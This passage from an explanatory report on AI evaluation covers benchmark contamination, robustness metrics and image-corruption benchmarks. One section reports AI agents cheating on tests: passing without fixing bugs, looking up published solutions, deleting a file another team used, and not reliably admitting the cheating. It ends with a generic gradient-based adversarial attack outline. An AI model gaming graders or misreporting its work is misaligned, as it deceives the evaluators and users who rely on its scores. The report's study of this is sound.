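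OpenAI's questioning establishes that models remember some tasks, but not how many points this adds to their scores. A direct way to find out is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI did in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They started from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems in words. People wrote more than a thousand new problems for a private set called GSM1k, matching the originals on such things as the number of steps and how often people solved them. (Another test, GSM-Symbolic, alters the existing questions instead.)

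Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that found the text of GSM8K more predictable, a hint that they had trained on it, tended to drop further, but the relationship was loose. Even the models with the clearest signs of overfitting solved many problems they could not have seen, so contamination in school mathematics in 2024 inflated some scores by several points but did not create the ability to solve such problems. The effect may well be larger where one remembered detail decides whether an answer passes, as in some of the SWE-bench tasks.

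### Passing without doing the task

Automatic graders check a proxy for the task. For example, a tester may want a bug fixed, but the grader only checks that certain tests pass, and an agent can sometimes make them pass without fixing the bug. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as any action that breaks the rules of a task or falls outside its scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive.

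In late 2025, successful cheating still looked rare. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, searched the records of its own tests. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five with code that would not have fixed the problem, and it found no such cases for the four other models it checked. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found far more cheating in newer models. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited each attempt. Excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Stern instructions with a threat of automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning than without one. The difference from CAISI's result is partly due to the tasks, since past hacking challenges have published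 solutions that an agent with internet access can look for.

The rate also depends on what an agent has been led to expect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), its test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. The table also includes three results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

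| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These percentages should not be subtracted from a model's score on another benchmark, because they describe behaviour in Gray Swan's own scenarios and some of what they count would not raise a score elsewhere. In one run, for example, an agent instructed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table does show that models differ enormously, so unaudited success rates may overstate what some models can do much more than others. Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend towards more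 or less cheating as models became more capable.

Checking for cheating is laborious because asking the model whether it cheated is not enough. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses another model to flag suspicious runs, and people review the records before it publishes a result.

### When a score is too low

Faulty labels can also make accuracy understate a model's ability. Tsipras and colleagues found that models were more than ten percentage points less accurate on ImageNet pictures with several objects than on other pictures. The difference almost vanished when they accepted the name of any object in the picture, because the models had often named one that was there but wasn't the official label. Annotators without special training mostly couldn't tell the models' answers from the official labels. Allowing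 five guesses per picture, as the ImageNet contest did, largely corrects this problem, but it also counts real mistakes as correct on pictures of a single object.

Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified lowered scores while contamination raised them. Errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, also lowered scores. When some errors raise a score and others lower it, the effects can't be separated using the total alone, so it is unclear which is larger.

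A low score may also reflect weak elicitation, meaning the testers did not get the model to show what it can do. An agent works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds back the results. The research group Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Scores before and after such a change are hard to compare, and a failure with the old scaffold is weak evidence that the model could not do the task.

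Cheating can make it unclear whether a score is too high or too low. The research group METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. Research & Development World reports three estimates of the model's time horizon. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, as METR's rules normally require, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

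METR did not consider any of these estimates a sound measurement. The highest counts tasks on which the model cheated as successes, even though the model did not do the work. The lowest counts those tasks as failures, but the model may have been able to do some of them without cheating. To find out, testers would have to remove the shortcuts and run the tasks again.

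## How is robustness turned into a number?

A robustness test gives at least two scores, one for the original items and one for the changed ones. Researchers combine these scores in several ways, and which of two models looks more robust can depend on the method they choose. Suppose model A labels 90% of a set of photographs correctly, but only 60% after a computer damages them. Model B gets 70% of the originals right and 56% of the damaged copies. The score on the originals is called clean accuracy, and the score on the damaged copies is called perturbed accuracy.

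### Perturbed accuracy, drop and ratio

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% | A |
| Perturbed accuracy | 60% | 56% | A |
| Drop (clean − perturbed) | 30 points | 14 points | B |
| Ratio (perturbed ÷ clean) | 0.67 | 0.80 | B |

For someone choosing one of these models today, perturbed accuracy is more useful than the drop or the ratio. Model A gets more pictures right whether or not they are damaged, so it is the better choice for any mixture of clean and damaged pictures. But perturbed accuracy partly reflects general skill at the task, and it doesn't show how much accuracy the damage removed.

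The drop and the ratio measure how much accuracy a model loses to damage, and B is more robust by both. This could matter if worse damage is likely. If doubling the damage doubled each model's loss, A would fall to 30% and B only to 42%. Losses may not grow this way, so a careful tester measures accuracy at several levels of severity.

Some researchers report one minus the ratio, called the performance drop rate, which is 33% for A and 20% for B. Averaging the drop rates of individual items can be misleading. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −700%. These average to an apparent improvement of about 306%, although the average score is unchanged. The rate is also undefined if the original score is zero and the new one is not.

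Rabanser and colleagues calculate the ratio once for the whole test and cap it at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under changed conditions. Because of the cap, luck can lower the score but never raise it above 1, so an agent that the change does not affect will average slightly less than 1.

### Dividing by a reference model

Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others. Fog hides an object more than bright light does, so a 40% error rate in fog may be a better result than 30% in bright light. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, adjust for this by comparing each model with AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. Their test applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet pictures, each at five levels of severity. For each type:

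corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over the five levels) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same levels)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose a reference model gets 40% of the original photographs wrong and 80% of the damaged ones. A's corruption error is 40/80, or 50%, and B's is 44/80, or 55%. A again ranks first, because for a single type of damage this measure always ranks models in the same order as perturbed accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which divides the model's increase in error by the reference model's increase. That gives 30/40, or 75%, for A and 14/40, or 35%, for B, so B ranks first, as it does when models are ranked by their drop in accuracy.

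When a benchmark covers several types of damage, the choice of reference model can change the ranking, because dividing by the reference model's error rates gives more weight to errors on the types it handles well. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", which is true for putting scores on a common scale but not for ranking models with similar scores. Suppose model X gets 20% of brightened pictures and 60% of foggy ones wrong, while model Y gets 40% of each wrong. If the reference model's error rates are 50% on brightened pictures and 90% on foggy ones, X scores 53 and Y scores 62, so X ranks higher (lower scores are better). If the reference model's error rates are 90% and 50% instead, X scores 71 and Y still scores 62, so Y ranks higher.

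### Distance from a fitted line

More accurate models usually do better on changed data too, so a high perturbed accuracy may only reflect a high clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two by plotting many standard models, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted data on the vertical one. They stretch both scales near 0% and 100%, fit a straight line through the points, and define:

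effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − β(clean accuracy)

Here β is the accuracy the line predicts. A standard model should score about zero, and a positive score means a model does better than expected from its clean accuracy.

If the line predicts 65% perturbed accuracy at A's clean accuracy and 45% at B's, A's effective robustness is −5 points and B's is +11. B has the higher effective robustness whenever the line rises by more than four points between 70% and 90% clean accuracy, because A's perturbed accuracy is four points higher than B's.

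The drop and the ratio also compare models with a line, but that line is assumed rather than fitted to data. The drop treats two models as equally robust if they lose the same number of points, and the ratio does so if they lose the same proportion. In practice, models may follow neither pattern, and a fitted line allows for this. On Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 images, for example, an older model lost far more than the best one, both in points and in proportion.

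The result depends on which models and which ordinary test set are used to fit the line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, another image collection. Test sets from the two sources led to contradictory conclusions about which models were more robust. The paper instead predicts shifted accuracy from both test sets at once, which may require training more models to get a good fit.

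Effective robustness can also rise while a model's accuracy on shifted data falls. Suppose a special training method produced B from a model that got 62% of the damaged pictures right. B's effective robustness is +11 points, but its accuracy on those pictures is six points lower than the original model's. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted data after the method minus accuracy before it. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

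### The worst group and the worst change

All these measures average over test items, so good results on common items can make up for bad results on rare ones. To prevent this, the tester can divide the items into groups, calculate accuracy for each and report the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) did this with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, which makes four groups. A standard model averaged 97.3% accuracy, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

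If the tester groups the online shop's refund requests by currency, the system that fails on every foreign-currency request has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while the erratic system scores about 90%. The two systems may look the same if the tester groups requests by customer age instead.

Worst-group accuracy also assumes that the make-up of each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a test that changed the mix of bird species within a minority group. After the change, performance fell by about 35% for a training method that had been slightly ahead on this measure with the original data.

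Accuracy measured on small groups is noisy, and taking the minimum across groups biases the result downward. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of ten groups, and each group has 100 test items, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 85%. A benchmark with more groups will therefore tend to produce a lower figure, even if the model's true accuracy is still the same on every group.

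Robust accuracy looks for the worst case separately for each item. The model gets credit for an item only if it is right under every change that the rules allow:

robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ]

In this formula, *x*ᵢ is one of *n* items, *y*ᵢ is its correct answer, *f* is the model and δ is a change from the allowed set Δ. The bracketed term is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the minimum is 0 if any change in Δ makes the model answer incorrectly. The set Δ comes from the threat model, a statement of what an adversary may change, how much they may change it, and what they know about the system.

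If Δ is small, a tester can try everything in it. For example, Taori and colleagues score a model on its worst prediction among neighbouring frames of a video. Tiny adjustments to every pixel can be combined in far too many ways to try them all, so testers have to search for a harmful one. A weak search makes robust accuracy look higher than it is.

Robust accuracy is measured at one limit on how much the input can change, so it gives little information about larger changes. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes a curve that plots accuracy against attack strength. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracy and clean accuracy side by side, without combining them into one number, because the trade-off between them has two dimensions.

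### Whether the answers change

The drop measures only the net change. For A's accuracy to fall from 90% to 60%, at least 30% of its results must have changed from right to wrong. That share could be as high as 40% if another 10% changed from wrong to right. For B, the share of results that changed in either direction could be from 14% to 74%, so the model with the smaller drop could be the less stable one. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses a separate measure that counts the changes in each direction when a programming request is altered.

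*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) measures answer consistency, the share of questions on which a model's answers to several versions of the question all agree. Because this measure ignores correctness, it is useful when nobody knows the right answers, but it also gives a perfect score to a program that always gives the same answer.

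The result also depends on the number of versions. If a model answers each version correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it gets all five versions right 77% of the time but all 24 versions right only 29% of the time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used 24 versions and compared their models with a random baseline of this kind. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoid much of this dependence by comparing pictures in pairs, such as consecutive frames of a slowly tilting picture. Their flip probability is the share of pairs for which the model's answer changes.

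### Repeated runs of the same task

Two common measures for agents are based on *k* attempts at each task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct result. Pass@k suits programming problems with good automatic tests, since they can identify a successful attempt.

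The shop's two systems both have a success rate of 90%, but eight attempts at each request separate them.

| | Always solves the same 90% of tasks | Solves any task with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| Pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. Any other system with a 90% success rate has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%, depending on how much its chance of success varies from task to task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the lower limit in a more general form and suggests using the distance from it to check whether attempts are independent. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o had a success rate of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%.

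To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k estimate = (*c* choose *k*) ÷ (*n* choose *k*)

Suppose an agent succeeds on nine of ten runs of a task. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. The tester then averages the estimates across all tasks.

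This is lower than the true pass^8 of an agent with a 90% chance of success, which is 43%. But such an agent also succeeds on all ten runs about 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is the true 43%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give 43% for nine successes out of ten, but would average about 55% over many repetitions.

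The matching formula for pass@k is 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) ÷ (*n* choose *k*). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the shortcut of using the observed success rate consistently underestimates pass@k. Both formulas assume that one run does not affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged, so the tester has to restore the shop's database before each run.

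Pass^k depends on skill as well as consistency, since an agent that never succeeds scores zero. Rabanser and colleagues try to measure consistency alone. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the result never changed. This formula corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint.

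With few runs, this measure makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts by chance should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2, because chance moves its observed success rate away from half.

### Weak models and hidden failures

The ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy can make a weak model look robust. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, point out that an untrained model that guesses at random gets a perfect ratio of 1, because damaging the pictures cannot make its guesses worse. They therefore compare ratios only between models with similar clean accuracy, which rules out comparing models A and B.

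The ratio also favors models that are only slightly better than guessing. On questions with four options, a fall from 30% to 25% gives a ratio of 0.83, although the model is now no better than guessing. Subtracting the guessing rate from both scores before dividing would correct this. If A and B were answering questions with two options, the guessing rate would be 50%. A would keep 10 of its 40 points above that rate, and B would keep 6 of its 20. Their ratios would fall from 0.67 to 0.25 for A and from 0.80 to 0.30 for B, which would narrow B's lead.

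Ratios based on repeated runs have the same weakness. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate and calls the result robustness. An agent that solves the same 5% of tasks every time would score a perfect 1.

Averaging over different kinds of damage creates another problem. Suppose the perturbed accuracies of A and B are averages over three conditions.

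| | Blur | Noise | Fog | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Model B | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% | 54% |

A has the better average but is nearly useless in fog. The average also treats the three conditions as equally common. If half of the pictures were foggy and the rest were split evenly between blur and noise, A's accuracy would be 52.5% and B's 55.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as an average weighted by how often each type occurs in the world, but mCE weights all 15 types equally. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests language models on altered questions, reports the range of results for each category of change along with the average drop.

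Even the lowest figure in the table can overstate how many pictures a model gets right under every condition. Model A fails on 20% of pictures when they are blurred, 30% with noise and 70% in fog. If these are mostly different pictures, A may get none right under all three conditions. Its robust accuracy over the three could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, and calculating it requires the results for each picture.

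## How are image classifiers tested on changed images?

Researchers can damage existing photographs or collect new pictures that differ from the training images in a known way. Five test collections from 2019 and 2020 served as models for later tests of both kinds.

| Benchmark | Size | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (2019) | 50,000 photographs, with 75 damaged copies of each | The photograph and its label | Type and severity of damage |
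| ImageNet-A (2019) | 7,500 photographs in 200 categories | The categories | Whatever made a reference network fail |
| ObjectNet (2019) | About 50,000 photographs in 313 categories | The kind of object | Background, rotation and viewpoint |
| ImageNet-R (2020) | 30,000 pictures in 200 categories | The categories | Style and material, such as paintings and toys |
| WILDS (2020) | Ten datasets with 6,515 to 539,502 examples each | The task | Hospital, camera, region, year and so on |

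The first published scores on these tests come from models of 2019 and 2020 and are a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Damaged copies of ImageNet photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich use the mean corruption error to score classifiers on ImageNet-C. The test includes 15 kinds of image damage, each at five levels of severity, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults. For example, motion blur imitates a moving camera, and frost imitates ice on the lens. Where possible, the programs that apply the damage also vary it at random, so the fog differs from one photograph to the next.

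Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these kinds of damage, and to say so clearly if they did. They wanted to test how a network performs on damage it wasn't trained on, and earlier work had found that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for others. They allowed training with other distortions.

In the first results, ResNet-50, a smaller version of the 2015 contest winner, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on undamaged photographs. On damaged ones, it made 77% as many, averaged over the 15 types of damage. The figure ranged from 57% for changes in brightness to 89% for a frosted-glass blur. On the relative measure, which counts only the extra errors that damage causes, ResNets were no better than AlexNet.

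### New pictures of familiar objects

ImageNet's creators told their annotators to leave out paintings and drawings. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected such images for ImageNet-R. They searched mainly on Flickr for category names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami" and "tattoo". Online workers picked out the pictures that showed the object, and graduate students checked their selections. The team left out categories that are hard to tell apart, such as similar breeds of terrier, so that any wrong answer would be an obvious mistake.

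ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs in the 200 categories and 63.9% of the renditions. Training it first on about ten times as many labelled photographs lowered its error on renditions by only one percentage point. Training on artificially distorted pictures helped more, and the best combination of such methods reduced the error to 53.2%.

A rendition differs from a photograph in texture, colour and shape at once, so readers can't tell from the score which of these caused an error. Hendrycks and colleagues built a separate test from Google Street View pictures of shops, changing one factor at a time. Classifiers trained on North American shopfronts made roughly twice as many errors on French ones, while an older camera or an earlier year mattered much less. The team also gathered 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on ImageNet-C's artificial blur tracked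 results on real blur.

ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that a network misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded pictures from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and a search engine. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture, and discarded the picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category a probability above 15%. They then limited how often any one mistake could appear, such as confusing a Persian cat with a lynx, and chose clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, for example, they started with 81,413 photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and the final selection had 80.

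A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.2% of ImageNet-A correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs in these categories. Such a low score was almost inevitable because the team had chosen the pictures to make this design fail. It also doesn't show how often the network fails in practice, since the filter removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures. Other designs also failed on the same pictures, which is more informative. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, and a transformer called DeiT-base scored 28.2%. The graduate students who built the test estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%.

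*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) borrows the idea of a control from laboratory experiments. It randomises the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint to stop classifiers from using shortcuts, such as recognising a chair by the floor under it. Codesota's *ObjectNet* page describes a crowdsourced system for taking the photographs. The objects are movable household items that are not too large or too fragile, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Of the 313 categories, 113 overlap with ImageNet's, and those 113 contain 18,574 photographs. ObjectNet's licence forbids training on any of its photographs.

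*ObjectNet* reports that performance was 40 to 45% lower on its images than on other benchmarks. The test randomised three factors but did not control others, such as clutter. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that many of the pictures show cluttered scenes, and that the original test gave classifiers the whole scene rather than the object alone. ImageNet photographs often show a single isolated object, so clutter may account for some of the drop.

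### Shifts between hospitals, cameras and countries

For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists to find data shifts that cause problems in real applications. They divided each of the ten datasets by source. In one, a model detects breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. In another, it identifies 182 animal species in photographs from wildlife cameras that were not used in training. In a third, it classifies how buildings and land are used, with satellite images from before 2013 for training and from 2016 onwards for testing. Its score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. Some of the datasets contain text, program code or molecules instead of images.

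A model trained to find heads of wheat in pictures of European fields may do worse on North American ones because it was trained on a different continent, or because the wheat there grows more densely, which makes it harder to count wherever the model was trained. Koh and colleagues therefore preferred to keep the test images fixed and vary the training images. On wheat, a model trained partly on images from the test regions scored 63.3%, and one trained without them scored 49.6%. On the satellite images, the scores were 48.6% and 32.3%.

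The headline hospital result does not use this comparison. Accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the unfamiliar one, but part of that difference could be because the unfamiliar hospital's images were harder. The 70.3% figure also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

Koh and colleagues tried three training methods intended to make models robust to such shifts. None clearly beat ordinary training on any of the image datasets. The researchers also left out datasets where the shift barely lowered performance, including one for recognising objects seen from cars in different places. WILDS therefore shows that a change of hospital or country can substantially lower performance, but not how often this happens.

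### Models that train on the web

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R test how a model handles unfamiliar pictures only if the model has not trained on similar ones. That was easy to ensure when everybody trained on ImageNet. This condition may not have held even for some of the first ImageNet-R results. Training on about a billion Instagram pictures could help, but the team discounted this because Instagram contains renditions, the kind of picture in ImageNet-R.

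OpenAI's CLIP made it clear that a classifier can beat another on changed images and still do worse on ordinary ones. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and it classifies a picture by finding the category name that fits best. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists a version of CLIP that gets 69% of ImageNet-R right, compared with 36% for the original ResNet-50. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, that version gets 63% right and ResNet-50 gets 76%.

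To find out whether CLIP had simply seen the test pictures or close copies of them, researchers used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. A CLIP model trained on it does about as well as OpenAI's. They removed duplicates, which left 200 million pictures, and added ImageNet's training set. Then, for each test picture, they deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet picture was.

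Deleting training pictures lowered accuracy surprisingly little. For a test made of sketches, deleting 8.3 million pictures lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14% on the sketches. For ImageNet-R, deleting 5.7 million pictures lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

Deleting the sketches of dogs from the training data still leaves the sketches of cats. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train a program that sorted the remaining web pictures. With a strict threshold, the program picked out 57 million photographs. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of that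 size and tested them on benchmarks from which they had removed pictures in the wrong style.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Leaving renditions out of the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not lower accuracy on photographs. This held for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger sets but could not check.

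This result is compatible with the 2023 paper's, although they present it as a direct challenge. The training set in the earlier experiment still contained at least 11 million renditions, and a model trained on drawings of many things may recognize a drawing of something new even if a model trained only on photographs mostly does not. Some of CLIP's robustness was also real. On ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on random web pictures, so varied web photographs do seem to help with unusual photographs.

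### New distortions and a test against people

Blur and noise are common on the web too. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C and easily found examples. Recent models also scored so well on ImageNet-C that their scores barely differed. Even before web-scale training, some models had in effect practised on the test, despite the rule against it. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that some training methods improved ImageNet-C scores only because their artificial distortions resembled the ones in the test.

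The replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions chosen to be too strange to appear often on the web. It merges 285 ImageNet categories into 16 groups, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs in each. Applying each distortion at five levels produces about 131,000 test images. The hardest level is set so that either people or a standard model could only guess.

Nineteen students then took the test in a darkened booth. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to click on one of 16 icons. High scores earned small bonuses. The table compares the students with EVA-G, the model with the highest average. Random guessing would score about 6%.

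| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | EVA-G | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other photographs of matching colour replace its tiles | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Short, slanted strokes replace all detail | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Blocks slide sideways and colours separate | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares become lighter and darker | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
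| Geometric shapes | Circles, stars and squares cover it | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Small patches of other photographs cover it | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both better than the average person. A ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. In similar experiments a few years earlier, people had easily beaten the best models. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so each figure for the best person is the highest score among about six people, and the 55.2% average of those figures combines scores from different people.

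EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. At the strongest setting, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models get the answer from small pieces of background. A model that does this uses faint clues well but has not necessarily recognised the object. The models also tended to make different mistakes from the students.

Some of the pictures look impossible to classify, so Li and colleagues checked that they still contained enough information. They trained one model on the distortions, which raised its accuracy from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. They do not recommend this as a way to make models robust. They also compared the images statistically and found that LAION-C differs more from LAION's pictures than ImageNet-C does, which is better evidence of novelty than low scores alone. The drawback is that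 the distortions are unrealistic, because cameras do not produce effects such as slanted strokes.

### Image tests in 2026

The older collections remain in use. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (October 2026), a study of how to predict a classifier's mistakes, uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Much of the new work concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests them on damaged images at several severities and finds that robustness does not simply increase with a model's size. It also notes that researchers have studied these models less systematically than classifiers.

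Testing a model on damaged images may miss other ways it can fail. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) argues that blur and noise mainly test perception, and adds meaningful but distracting content to test the reasoning that follows. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how much a model's internal representation of an image changes when the image is altered, which requires no labels.

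It is unclear how the strongest models of late 2026 compare with people on unfamiliar distortions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their LAION-C scores probably understate what current models can do. A new comparison would have to establish that the models had not trained on LAION-C. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, but the images and the code for making them are public.

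## How is robustness to a deliberate adversary measured?

The image tests described so far use a fixed set of pictures, so a tester can run the model on all of them and count the errors. Robust accuracy depends on the worst change an opponent is allowed to make, so the tester has to search for harmful changes, and a failed search does not prove that none exist.

An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. If a tester finds harmful changes for 400 of 1,000 pictures, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that limit to 30%. Other methods give a lower limit by proving that no allowed change can alter the model's answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that these proofs often underestimate robustness substantially, and that calculating the exact figure is impractical for large networks.

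### Searching within a limit of 8/255

The most widely studied threat model for images limits how far each pixel value may move. A digital colour picture stores three numbers for every pixel, each from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, a limit that researchers write as 8/255. They chose this limit so that the change should not alter a picture's correct label. For ImageNet, RobustBench uses 4/255. The attacker also has white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model, including its weights.

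A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 of these numbers, and each can take up to 17 values within the limit. The count of possible pictures has nearly 3,800 digits, so nobody can try them all. But the attacker can use the gradient, a calculation that shows how a small change in each number would affect the model's error. Developers use gradients to adjust a network's weights during training, and an attacker can use them to adjust the picture instead:

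1. For each number in the picture, calculate whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error.
2. Move every number a small step in the harmful direction.
3. If any number is now more than 8 away from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat until the model gives a wrong answer or the attacker runs out of time.

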